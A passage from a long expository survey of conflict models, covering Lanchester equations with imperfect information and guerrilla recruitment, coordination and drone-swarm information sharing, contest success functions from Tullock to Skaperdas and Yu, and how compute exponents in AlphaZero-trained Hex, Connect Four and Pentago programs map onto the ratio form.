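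Only one Israeli tank could fire at a time, while all six Syrian tanks could. With equally good tanks, the loss equations predict that the Syrians would destroy 18 Israeli tanks before losing their own six, so the battalion would still win if it fought on. This assumes the Israelis can tell which Syrian tanks they have knocked out. If they cannot, and spread their fire over all six positions, the Syrians destroy the whole battalion and have about one tank left. Neither the terrain nor the lack of information is enough by itself for the smaller side to win.

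Atkinson and colleagues also added a limit on how many losses a side will accept. A force that cannot identify dead targets, can deploy only a third of its units at once and withdraws after losing three quarters of them needs about four times the enemy's effectiveness, or twice the numbers, to break even. They suggested that such penalties could explain the rule that attackers need three times the defenders' strength. In this example, attackers need nine times the effectiveness, or three times the numbers, if the defenders occupy only about 45% of the positions the attackers are shooting at.

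Better ground is less valuable when neither side can identify dead targets. Suppose that one force can deploy a quarter of its units and its equally large enemy can deploy half. The first force needs 1.7 times the enemy's effectiveness if both sides can identify dead targets, but only 1.2 times if neither can.

### Fire that hits the wrong people

Poor information can also create enemies. Guerrillas often hide among civilians, so unaimed fire kills civilians, and some of the survivors join the guerrillas. In the model that Kress describes, the regulars produce civilian casualties at a rate of

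kR(1 − m)(1 − G/P)

where P is the size of the population, and recruitment rises with this rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that every civilian killed produces s recruits. When the guerrillas are a tiny part of the population, their numbers grow if s(1 − m) is greater than m. If half the regulars' fire is aimed, this takes more than one recruit per civilian killed. If a tenth is aimed, one recruit for every nine civilians is the break-even point, and anything above that makes the guerrillas grow.

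The number of regulars does not appear in this condition. Sending more of them makes the insurgency grow or decline faster, but information determines which of the two happens. This result assumes that recruitment is strictly proportional to casualties and that the regulars fire as much as they can whatever they know, although a commander could order his troops to fire only at identified targets.

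Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, described an earlier result from this kind of model. Under assumptions he called reasonable, a government with imperfect information can never eradicate the insurgents and can at best contain them. There may be two stable stalemates, one with little government violence and one with a lot. In the first, a small change in the balance of forces can quickly bring down the government. Kress thought events in Afghanistan and Syria had confirmed that containment was the best available outcome. The insurgents later won in Afghanistan in 2021 and in Syria in 2024. This fits his warning about fragile stalemates, but the model is hard to contradict because it allows either stalemate or defeat whenever information is imperfect.

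### Coordination between separate groups

Coordination decides whether units can bring their strength to bear on the same enemy. The simplest equations for several groups come from Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*. In their area-fire version, army i loses units at the rate

dXᵢ/dt = −Xᵢ × Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼXⱼ

where xⱼ is the effectiveness of army j and cᵢⱼ is the share of its fire that it directs at army i. Each army divides its fire equally among its enemies. When one army fights two allies, it must send half its fire at each, while both allies fire only at it. It then wins only if its effectiveness times its numbers is more than twice the allies' combined total. Against n allies, it needs n times the total.

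The whole penalty comes from dividing fire equally, and a well-led army might do better. Kress describes Lin and MacKay's proof that a force using aimed fire against several types of enemy should concentrate on one type at a time. It should start with the type that has the highest product of the danger it poses and the rate at which the force can destroy it.

*Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) treats each side as a network of positions. In simplified form, the number of units at position i changes as

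dAᵢ/dt = arrivals from linked positions − departures − Σⱼ βᵢⱼBⱼ

where βᵢⱼ is the rate at which one enemy unit at position j destroys units at position i, and is zero if the two positions are not in contact. One network therefore describes where a side can move its units and another whom they can fight. The study used a computer to search for the best networks for one side and gave the other random ones. A force with optimised networks consistently defeated an opponent of equal size with more firepower.

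The optimised forces put their main centres of movement and fire in the same places, an arrangement the study compares with the German panzer divisions of 1940–41. In some settings, certain positions were sacrificed to draw enemy fire away from the rest, like a feint. Since the other side's networks were random, the study probably overstates the value of organisation against a competent enemy.

The networked model represents coordination only as the movement of units and leaves out the making of decisions. Kalloniatis, Zuparic and colleagues have developed models that include decisions by combining Lanchester's equations with the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how separate rhythms fall into step. Each decision-maker goes repeatedly through a cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and θᵢ is the point that decision-maker i has reached:

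dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) × Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the natural speed of decision-maker i, N is the number of decision-makers and K is the strength of the links between them. The links speed up those who are behind and slow down those who are ahead. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the group keeps in step. The simplest way to join the two models is to multiply a side's fighting effectiveness by ρ.

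Synchrony appears only when the strength of the links, K, exceeds a threshold, K*. For a large group in which everyone is linked to everyone else and natural speeds follow a bell-shaped curve called the Cauchy distribution, the degree of synchrony is ρ = √(1 − K*/K). Doubling K from 1.1 to 2.2 times the threshold multiplies ρ, and so effectiveness, by about 2.4. Doubling it again adds only about 19%, which under the square law is worth about 9% more units. In this model, better communication therefore helps a force that can barely coordinate much more than one that already coordinates well. This result comes from the mathematics of synchrony and the assumption that effectiveness is proportional to ρ, not from measurements of real forces.

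MacKay asked how many units a side should take out of the fighting to support the rest. If effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit, raised to a power κ, a side is strongest under the square law when the share of its units in support is κ/2. If 10% more support per fighting unit raises effectiveness by about 5%, then κ is 0.5 and the best share is a quarter. He had headquarters and reserves in mind, but the same calculation applies to scouts and signallers.

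### Drones that share what they find

Clark and colleagues measured the value of sharing information in a drone simulation separate from their swarm battle. Between 4 and 20 underwater drones search an area with sonar. Each drone takes an equal strip, sweeps it back and forth and returns to base. Drones fail or are destroyed at random along the way, and the area a lost drone has searched counts only if another drone brings its data back.

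In one version, neighbouring drones exchange data where their strips meet. If a drone is lost, its neighbours hold its data and the survivors rearrange their paths to cover its strip. In the other, they share nothing. Clark and colleagues ran about 6.5 million simulations with sharing and 3.2 million without, varying the number of drones, their sonar and communication ranges, and the loss rate.

As in the swarm battle, they found an effective swarm size that put all the results on a single curve. Without sharing it is

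VSN/(λA)

where V is the drones' speed, S their sonar range, N their number, λ the rate at which they are lost and A the area. A drone travels V/λ on average before it is lost, and its sonar covers a strip 2S wide, so an effective size of 1 means that the drones could search twice the area in their average lifetimes. With sharing, N − 1 replaces N.

Drones that did not share needed about three times the effective size of those that did to cover 20% of the area, and about ten times to cover 80%. Since effective size is proportional to the number of drones, sharing had the same effect as having three to ten times as many drones. Coverage was almost complete at an effective size of about 1 with sharing and more than 10 without it.

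Without sharing, coverage rises slowly because a strip counts only if its drone survives the whole search. Ignoring the journeys to and from the area, the chance of this is e^(−1/(2E)), where E is the effective size. This gives 20% coverage at E = 0.31, 80% at 2.2 and 95% at 10. The last few per cent require a much larger E because almost every drone has to come back. A group that shares information keeps what its lost drones found.

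Multiplying speed, sonar range or numbers by a fixed factor cannot turn one curve into the other, because the factor would have to grow with the required coverage. This is clearer evidence that information can change a scaling law than the ambush equations provide. However, sharing both preserved data and let the survivors change their plans, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

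The simulations also favored sharing information. Clark and colleagues assumed that the whole swarm learned of a loss immediately, although in reality the news would spread by one strip with each sweep. That delay would matter more in larger swarms. The losses were random, so no enemy tried to interrupt communication or use it to find the drones. Clark and colleagues did not test the results on hardware.

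Clark and colleagues mention one live exercise, in which United States military academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against one another. Drones that a central program assigned to different targets did better than drones that each chased the nearest enemy. Swarm size also played a major role, but the paper gives no figures for either effect.

### How long the advantage lasts

The equations for partial knowledge keep m constant, but intelligence goes out of date. Guerrillas move after an informer reports them, and reports wait in a queue before anyone analyses them. Kress (2014) described a model of this queue and its developers' conclusion that intelligence agencies should spend more on analysis and less on collection than they do. Reports can also be false, and acting on a false one wastes time and may kill civilians.

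Guerrillas also lose their concealment over time, because firing reveals their positions. Under Deitchman's equations, 200 guerrillas hidden among 5,000 places easily beat 1,000 regulars with equal marksmanship. But if the regulars suddenly located every guerrilla, the square law would apply from then on, and the regulars would win as long as they still outnumbered the guerrillas. They outnumber them until they have lost about 90% of their force. MacKay warned that troops who fight from dispersed positions must be able to regroup quickly if the enemy learns to aim at them. Guerrillas who cannot regroup have to leave before the enemy finds them.

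Hiding also limits what a force can do. Kress pointed out that insurgents rely on simple weapons such as small arms, homemade bombs and suicide attacks. They cannot concentrate or hold ground without becoming visible. Communicating can also expose a force, so Clark and colleagues limited their drones' communication range to 1 or 4 metres. A side that depends on hiding may therefore have to give up some of the benefits of coordination.

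### Tests against real conflicts

Very little of this theory has been tested against data. Schaffer's *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1968) extended the equations to small ambushes early in an insurgency, adding supporting weapons, morale and changes in effectiveness during the fight. The paper describes its models as inadequate for predicting the outcome of an insurgency but useful for checking casualty claims.

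Deitchman's equations can show how such a check might work. Since cR²/2 − bG stays constant, the losses on the two sides determine the ratio c/b. If a regular force lost 100 of its 1,000 men and claimed 200 kills, with b = 0.1, its claim would imply that c was about 0.0002. That is twice the higher value in the first example, and it would mean that the guerrillas had fewer than 500 places to hide. If they were in dense forest, the claim is probably false.

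*Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) lists studies that compare Lanchester-type models with data from the Second World War, the Vietnam War and the Syrian civil war. Deitchman's model is especially hard to test because the enemy of a hidden force does not know that force's size or losses. A historian with both sides' records could estimate c and b for many ambushes and check whether c falls as cover increases. Without such a study, the break-even figures show how strongly information could matter but not how much it has mattered in any war.

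## Tullock's lottery and Hirshleifer's logistic curve

Lanchester's laws take the size of each force as given, whereas economists usually ask how much each side will choose to spend. The answer depends on the contest success function, so economists have studied what the different formulas imply and what could produce them.

### The lottery

The economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a favour such as a monopoly or a government licence. Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth V. They spend x and y, and neither gets its money back. With r = 1, each dollar works like a ticket in a lottery with one prize, and the first firm's chance of winning is x/(x + y).

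The first firm chooses x to maximise its expected profit:

V × x^r/(x^r + y^r) − x

An extra dollar raises its expected winnings by rVx^(r−1)y^r/(x^r + y^r)², and the firm should keep spending until this falls to one dollar. Two identical firms spend the same amount in equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither firm wants to change on its own. Setting x = y reduces the condition to rV/(4x) = 1, so each firm spends

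x = rV/4

At r = 1, each firm spends a quarter of the prize. At r = 2, each spends half, and the expected profit falls to zero. Above r = 2, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to spend rV/4, because each would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing.

If winning is worth V₁ to one firm and V₂ to the other, dividing the first firm's condition by the second's gives x/y = V₁/V₂. At r = 1, the first firm's chance of winning is therefore V₁/(V₁ + V₂). If V₁ = 400 and V₂ = 100, the firms spend 64 and 16, the first wins 80% of the time, and their expected profits are 256 and 4.

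Skill does not change the ratio of the firms' spending, because a and b enter both firms' conditions in the same way. Two firms with equal stakes spend equal amounts even if one is 10% more skilled, and the more skilled firm wins 52% of the time. If its stake is half its rival's, it spends half as much as its rival and wins 35% of the time.

Spending in this model depends on the value of the prize, so a rich firm has no reason to spend ten times as much as a poor one on a prize that both value equally. Wealth matters only when the poor firm cannot afford what it would otherwise spend. If the prize is worth 100 and the poor firm has only 4, the rich firm's best choice at r = 1 is to spend 16, however rich it is, and the poor firm wins 20% of the time. This result assumes that both firms care only about expected profit and choose at the same time, and it would not hold if the rich firm had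 no other use for its money.

### When the higher effort always wins

As r rises, small differences in effort matter more. A side that makes 10% more effort than its opponent wins 52% of the time at r = 1, 62% at r = 5, 87% at r = 20 and 99% at r = 50. As r approaches infinity, the side that makes more effort always wins. Economists call this limit an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize but every bidder pays. Hirshleifer pointed out that Lanchester's deterministic battles are the same limiting case, with force adjusted for fighting effectiveness taking the place of bids.

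An all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which bids are predictable, because a rival who could predict a firm's bid would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, two identical firms can bid at random, with every amount between 0 and V equally likely. A bid of x then beats the rival's with probability x/V, so its expected winnings are x, which equals its cost. Every bid up to V earns an expected profit of zero, so neither firm has a reason to change. On average, each firm spends V/2 and together they spend the whole value of the prize, as they do at r = 2.

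### The objection to the ratio form

In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses the whole prize to an opponent that spends anything. Hirshleifer objected that this makes peace and surrender impossible, although nations do live in peace and sometimes surrender. If both sides spend nothing and split the prize, either can raise its share from half to all of it by spending a cent. If only one side spends nothing, the other can cut its own spending to almost nothing and still take everything, and then the side that gave up would gain by spending again.

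He proposed a logistic curve in which the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

The odds are e^(k(x − y)), so each extra unit of x multiplies them by e^k. An extra unit raises the chance of winning most when the two sides are equal, by about k/4. If kV/4 is no more than 1, the first dollar does not pay for itself, and both sides can spend nothing. With k = 0.04 and V = 100, each side spends nothing and has an expected profit of 50. In the lottery at r = 1, each would spend 25 and have an expected profit of 25.

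Surrender, where one side spends nothing, occurs when the stakes are unequal. Under the logistic curve, an extra dollar moves the odds equally far whichever side spends it. If the prize is worth more to one side, the last dollar spent cannot return exactly one dollar to each, so the two sides cannot both settle on a fixed positive amount. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the stakes are 400 and 100. The side with the larger stake spends 65.8 and gets 93.3% of the prize. The other spends nothing and keeps 6.7%. Its first dollar would return only about 25 cents, and matching its opponent's spending would leave it with a loss of about 16.

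A side that does nothing still keeps something because the gap between the efforts is finite, and the logistic curve reaches zero only at an infinite gap. Hirshleifer justified this by arguing that a victor has to spend resources finding and extracting the spoils, even without resistance. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, where information is poor and where the winner gets tired or distracted, and the ratio form on a uniform battlefield with full information. His argument works best if p is a share of the prize. It is harder to see why a side that does nothing should have a 6.7% chance of winning outright.

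If the stakes are only moderately unequal, or if they are equal and larger than 4/k, neither peace nor surrender is an equilibrium, and the sides have to randomise their spending. Economists have used the logistic curve less than the ratio form partly because of this complication.

Hirshleifer also objected to where the ratio form puts the greatest reward for extra effort. He thought that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger, and the logistic curve is steepest when the two sides are equal. He cited curves that the military historian Trevor Dupuy had drawn for battles between Allied and German forces, which were steepest close to equality. In the ratio form, each extra unit of effort adds more than the last only until the chance of winning reaches (r − 1)/(2r), which is 25% at r = 2 and 33% at r = 3. At r = 1 or below, returns diminish from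 the start. However, if effort grows by equal percentages instead of equal units, the ratio form is also steepest at equality, for any r.

### Gaps and ratios

Suppose 100 soldiers face 50 and win two times in three, as they would in the ratio form at r = 1. The logistic curve gives the same chance if k is about 0.014. If each side gains 900 soldiers, so that 1,000 face 950, the larger side's chance falls to 51% in the ratio form. Under the logistic curve it stays at 67%, because the gap is still 50. If both original armies are instead ten times as large, so that 1,000 face 500, the ratio form still gives 67%, but the logistic curve gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

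The first comparison seems to be a serious problem for the logistic curve, which gives 1,000 soldiers the same advantage over 999 as 3 have over 2. Hirshleifer conceded in 2000 that any reasonable allowance for chance would give the weaker side better odds in the larger battle (quoted in Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, 2016). But the ratio form is not obviously right about the second comparison. If 100 soldiers beat 50 two times in three, we might well expect 1,000 to beat 500 more often, since luck tends to average out in larger groups.

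### Skaperdas's axioms

Instead of judging the formulas by examples, Skaperdas asked which general properties lead to each of them. His five basic axioms are:

- The chances of winning are never negative and add up to one.
- More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others' chances.
- Only efforts matter, so two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances.
- If some contestants hold a smaller contest among themselves, their chances stay in the same proportion as in the full contest.
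- The result of that smaller contest does not depend on the efforts of anyone outside it.

Together these axioms imply that each contestant has a strength f(x), which depends only on its own effort x, and that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all contestants. They do not determine f, and the two forms differ in the additional axiom that does.

Scale invariance requires the chances to stay the same when every effort is multiplied by the same number. Then f(tx)/f(ty) must equal f(x)/f(y) for any t, which is true only if f is a power of x, and this gives the ratio form. Translation invariance requires the chances to stay the same when every effort increases by the same amount. Then f(x + d)/f(y + d) must equal f(x)/f(y), which is true only if f is an exponential, and this gives the logistic curve. In the example of 100 against 50, scale invariance would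 keep the chances the same at 1,000 against 500, and translation invariance would keep them the same at 1,000 against 950.

*New contest success functions* (2014) derives the whole family of formulas in between, which satisfy a mixture of the two axioms. For example, if the chances stay the same when every side's x + c is multiplied by the same number, where x is the side's effort and c is a constant, then its strength is (x + c)^r. A side that makes no effort therefore still has some strength.

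The axioms about smaller contests place no limits on a contest between two sides, because it contains no smaller contest. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that proofs of this kind need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. Alcalde and Dahm offer a scale-invariant alternative for two sides, in which the stronger side's chance is 1 − ½(y/x)^r. At r = 1, this gives 100 soldiers a 75% chance against 50, compared with 67% under Tullock's lottery. For a war between two sides, scale invariance therefore implies only that the chance depends on the ratio of efforts, and doesn't determine the exact curve.

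The requirement of constant proportions is also doubtful for larger contests. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages observed that it gives a team with no chance of winning a tournament no chance of winning any match in it. They replaced it with an axiom that sets the logarithm of the odds in a match between two contestants equal to the difference between their chances in the whole contest. For two sides, their formula is

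p = ½ + ½[h(x) − h(y)]

with p limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here h is any increasing function of effort. Adding scale invariance makes h logarithmic, and the formula becomes

p = ½ + (β/2) × ln(x/y)

where β sets how much effort counts. Economists had generally believed that a difference form must violate scale invariance, and this formula shows that it need not, since the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. It also passes the test that troubled Hirshleifer. With a fixed gap, the weaker side's chance improves as both armies grow. The main contrast with the ratio form is that a large enough advantage makes victory certain.

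Their axiom also implies, oddly, that even a team certain to win the tournament would win at most 73% of its matches against the weakest entrant. The difference between two teams' chances of winning the tournament cannot exceed 1, so the odds in any match cannot exceed e to 1.

### Noise that adds and noise that multiplies

The same formulas also follow from assumptions about luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews derivations in which each side's performance combines effort with random noise, and the better performance wins.

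If noise is added to each side's effort, the chance of winning depends on the gap between efforts. Normally distributed noise gives the probit form, in which this chance follows the cumulative normal curve. Stanescu and colleagues' StarCraft forecast uses this form, with the difference between two Lanchester strengths as the gap. Noise with an extreme value distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, gives Hirshleifer's logistic curve.

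If noise multiplies effort, the result depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Suppose one side's performance is x × θ₁ and the other's is y × θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The first side wins if θ₂/θ₁ is less than x/y. The ratio of two such draws is less than t with probability t/(1 + t), so the first side's chance of winning is x/(x + y), which is Tullock's lottery. For other values of r and for more than two contestants, the noise must have an inverse exponential distribution. Jia and colleagues interpret r as a measure of noise, with a low r meaning luck counts for more.

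Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of inverse exponential noise has an extreme value distribution. The ratio form is therefore the logistic curve with the logarithm of effort in place of effort. Elo, for example, uses the logistic curve with ratings that are logarithms of strength.

The choice between the forms thus depends on how the noise grows with the size of the contest. Under the logistic curve the noise stays the same however large the armies are, and in the ratio form it grows in proportion to them. In the simplest picture of a battle, each soldier's performance varies independently, so the noise in the gap grows with the square root of the total number of soldiers, which fits neither form. If 100 soldiers then beat 50 two times in three, 1,000 beat 950 about 55% of the time and beat 500 about 91% of the time. Both figures lie between those of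 the two standard forms. In real battles some luck, such as bad weather or a commander's mistake, affects a whole army at once, which moves the result back towards the ratio form.

Tullock's lottery also follows from a more concrete model. Suppose two laboratories compete to design a product, each trial produces a design of random quality, and the best design wins a patent. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so if the laboratories run x and y trials, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Jia and colleagues credit this result to Baye and Hoppe, who extended it to patent races in which the first success wins. In these races, the chance of winning depends on each firm's rate of success per unit of time. If that rate is proportional to spending raised to a power r of no more than 1, and firms hardly discount the future, the race is nearly the same as a contest in the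 ratio form with exponent r.

The probabilities in a contest success function can come from the contestants' ignorance rather than from luck. *Foundations for Contest Success Functions* (Corchón and Dahm, 2008) models an official who awards a prize to whichever contestant he prefers, given their efforts and his own taste. His choice is not random, but the contestants do not know his taste, so from their point of view each has a probability of winning. The ratio form can result if his taste multiplies the effect of effort, and a difference form results if his taste is added to it. This approach works well for two contestants but has problems with three or more.

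### Draws and head starts

All the formulas so far produce a winner every time. The best-known way to allow for draws, which Loury introduced and Blavatskyy later derived from axioms, adds a constant s to the total strength:

p = f(x) / (s + f(x) + f(y))

The constant s acts like a third contestant whose effort never changes, and the contest is a draw when that contestant wins. Draws therefore become rarer as both sides increase their effort. If f(x) = x and s = 50, efforts of 100 and 50 lead to a draw 25% of the time, while efforts of 1,000 and 500 lead to one only about 3% of the time.

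*Contests with draws* (Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, 2019) proposed a form in which draws depend on how equal the two sides are. In its simplest example, two candidates for promotion compete on two tasks, and a candidate must win both to be promoted. If one candidate wins each task with probability q, he is promoted with probability q², and the contest is drawn with probability 2q(1 − q). The chance of a draw is highest, at 50%, when the candidates are equal, and it does not depend on how hard they both try. Yıldızparlak had found in 2018 that this kind of formula fitted soccer results better than Loury's. That makes sense for sport, where one expects draws to be more common when teams are well matched, rather than when they are poor.

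Any estimate of r depends on how we treat draws. In the promotion example, suppose one candidate makes twice the effort of the other, so that q is 2/3. He wins 44% of the time, loses 11% and draws 44%. If we discard the draws, his odds are 4 to 1, which implies r = 2. If we count each draw as half a win, as Elo does, his score is 67%, which implies r = 1. The underlying tasks have r = 1, so the Elo convention recovers the right value here.

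Under Loury's formula, counting draws as half a win gives (s/2 + f(x)) / (s + f(x) + f(y)). Each side now has a strength of s/2 before it makes any effort, which economists call a head start. Yu derived a general formula with head starts from axioms, first posted in 2025, in which each side's strength is

b + ax^r

Here b is the head start, which can differ between the sides, and a is the skill term, as before.

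Scale invariance rules out head starts, because an advantage that does not grow with effort matters less when efforts are large. Yu replaced scale invariance with a weaker axiom about the harm that contestants do to one another. Take three contestants with efforts of 2, 1 and 0, each with strength 1 + x, where x is effort. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the first had made no effort, the second's chance would have been 1/2, so the first's effort reduces the second's chance by a third. The second's effort reduces the first's chance by a sixth, so the first does twice as much harm. If all the efforts double, the chances change but this ratio does not, and Yu's axiom requires only that the ratio stay constant.

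Head starts also answer much of Hirshleifer's objection. If each side has a head start of 50 and r = 1, a side that makes no effort keeps some chance of winning. When the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 41 in equilibrium, and the second spends nothing and keeps a 35% chance. When the prize is worth 100 to each, neither side spends anything. Peace and surrender can therefore occur without the odds depending on the difference in effort, provided a side that makes no effort still has some strength.

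### How data could separate the forms

Economists have tested these functions far less than they have derived them. Jia and colleagues explain that testing is difficult mainly because researchers usually cannot observe effort. Studies have used casualties or troop numbers instead, but these leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Errors in measuring effort bias the estimates.

Results can also influence effort. In basketball, a team that is far ahead rests its best players, and a team that can no longer reach the playoffs may stop trying. When Jia fitted contest functions to NBA results, he removed every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after the third quarter, and every regular-season game after 31 March. Another remedy is to find a variable that affects the result only through effort, as researchers on civil conflict have tried to do with rainfall.

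Some data sets yield no estimate. If every contestant in one group beats every contestant in another, the fit keeps improving as the first group's estimated strength grows, so no best value exists. Jia and colleagues also recommend contests between two individuals, since a team's performance depends on how well its members work together and whether some leave the effort to others.

Even good data may not distinguish the formulas. In 1965 Burke and Zinnes found that the probit form predicted three sets of data considerably better than the logistic form. A year later Hohle found the logistic form more accurate on all six sets he examined. A later survey concluded that telling them apart statistically would take an unrealistic amount of data. Jia and colleagues suggest using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed results are under each model.

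But it is much harder to tell whether the noise is normal or extreme value than whether the gap or the ratio matters. Once fitted to each other, the probit and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so it would take roughly 20,000 contests to tell them apart reliably. At 1,000 against 950, the ratio form and the logistic curve differ by about 15 points, so around 100 contests would be enough to tell them apart. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning under five formulas, all set to agree at 100 against 50.

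| Formula | 100 against 50 | 1,000 against 950 | 1,000 against 500 | 100 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, r = 1 | 67% | 51% | 67% | 99% |
| Logistic curve | 67% | 67% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Independent luck for each soldier | 67% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| Cubel and Sanchez-Pages's logarithmic form | 67% | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| Equal head starts of 5,000, r = 2 | 67% | 53% | 80% | 75% |

All five forms could fit a data set in which every contest had about the same total effort. To tell them apart, the data must include contests of very different sizes with the same effort ratio, and others with the same effort gap. The data must also include some very unequal contests, because only in those do the ratio and logarithmic forms differ noticeably. At eight to one, the ratio form gives the stronger side an 89% chance of winning, and the logarithmic form gives it 100%.

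Contests in which the sides choose their own efforts are unlikely to provide this variety. Two firms that value a prize equally spend the same amount in equilibrium, so a record of their contests contains no information about r. Someone other than the contestants has to set the efforts, independently of skill. Researchers can do this with programs that play board games by deciding how much computing power each program gets.

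## Board games in which computing power stands for numbers

Programs that play board games can easily play each other thousands of times, each with whatever computing power a researcher gives it. Several studies have used such games to measure how a program's chance of winning depends on its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Their main result is the compute exponent, which corresponds to r in the ratio form. Playing strength is proportional to compute raised to this exponent.

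### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has no draws, so the Elo expected score is the chance of winning. Larger boards make the game harder, and Jones used every size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

He trained his programs with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Given a position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats. The program starts with random moves and learns to play well without any human games.

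Jones trained about 200 models that differed in network size and in how long they were trained, and saved copies during training, which gave him 2,800 players. Each pair played 1,024 games, half with each colour, because moving first is an advantage. He calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million games and took the best player at each level of compute, since a network of the wrong size can waste compute.

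On every board, the best rating stayed at the level of random play until compute reached a certain amount, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 rating points. Dividing 500 by 400 gives a compute exponent of 1.25. A program with double its opponent's compute therefore has odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounded this to two thirds, but as Neumann and Gros pointed out, a two-thirds chance implies an exponent of 1. The difference grows with the advantage, and with ten times the compute, a program loses about 5% of its games at an exponent of 1.25 and about 9% at an exponent of 1.

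The straight line is good evidence for the ratio form. Under Hirshleifer's logistic curve, every extra operation would add the same number of points, so each tenfold increase in compute would add ten times as many points as the one before. On the 9 × 9 board, the line rises about 2,000 points over a roughly ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which is more than enough to tell the two forms apart.

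The exponent is less certain. Elo ratings can mislead when styles of play counter one another, so Jones also rated every program by its games against a single top player. These ratings were noisier and rose by about 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, which implies an exponent of 1.5 and a 74% chance of winning with double the compute. His fit also assumed the same slope for every board size, which seems reasonable because curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank as he included more small boards.

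### The random-draws model

Jones noticed that his two-thirds figure matches a simple game, which he credited to Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. This is Tullock's lottery again, with random numbers in place of the two laboratories' trial designs. Jones suggested that a Hex program might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. But he said the match could only count as serendipity on his evidence.

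An exponent other than 1 requires the number of draws to grow faster or more slowly than compute. With an exponent of 1.25, ten times the compute must produce about 18 times as many draws. An exponent below 1 would make sense if many of the extra strategies repeated ones the program already had.

The model can also represent skill, either as more draws or as better ones. If a 10% edge in skill means 10% more draws, a player with the edge and a tenth of the resources has 11 draws against 100 and wins 10% of the time. If the edge instead means that the skilled player draws numbers between 0 and 1.1 while the opponent draws numbers between 0 and 1, the skilled player wins 65% of the time with 10 draws against 100. This is because the skilled player has a 61% chance of drawing at least one number above 1, which the opponent can never match. Even an opponent with unlimited draws would win only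 39% of the time.

The second result depends on the opponent's draws having an upper limit. If the draws are exponentially distributed, and so have no limit, adding a fixed amount to each one has nearly the same effect as multiplying the number of draws by a fixed factor. A small advantage in skill can therefore beat a large advantage in resources if it lets a player do something the other cannot do at all, but not if it only makes good results somewhat more frequent.

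### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros also used AlphaZero, on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers trained each kind of program six times from different random starting points and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 players.

Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase. The compute exponent was 0.55 in both games. The relationship was linear for the average of several training runs as well as for the best ones.

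They measured the effect of network size separately, by training every network until compute no longer limited its strength. Strength was then proportional to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. A network ten times as large as its opponent therefore wins about 88% of games. The compute exponent is lower because a larger network needs more operations to evaluate each position and more games to train.

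The two exponents together determine the best network size for a given amount of compute. If strength grows as size to the power 0.88 and as compute to the power 0.55, the best size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a network about four times as large and use the rest of the compute for more games. Neumann and Gros's networks followed this rule. By the same rule, the networks in the original AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them, though those programs used a different type of network and played much larger games. In a contest with equal compute, choosing a better size would count as skill.

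The table compares the two exponents with the random-draws model.

| | Hex | Random draws | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent | 1.25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Elo points per tenfold compute | 500 | 400 | 220 |
| Chance of winning with double the compute | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Chance of winning with ten times the compute | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| Extra compute that offsets a 100-point edge | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
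| Extra compute that offsets a 10% edge in skill | 1.08 times | 1.10 times | 1.19 times |

In all three cases, a small advantage in skill does little to offset a large disadvantage in compute. A program that is 10% more skilled than its opponent but has a tenth of the compute wins about 6% of its games in Hex and 24% in Connect Four. To win half its games, it would need to be about 18 times as skilled as its opponent in Hex and 3.5 times as skilled in Connect Four.

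Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponent was so much higher in Hex. The games differ, and so do the networks, since Jones made his deeper as well as wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warned that better settings might change the exponents. The exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four might therefore apply only to programs trained this way.

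### Perfect play

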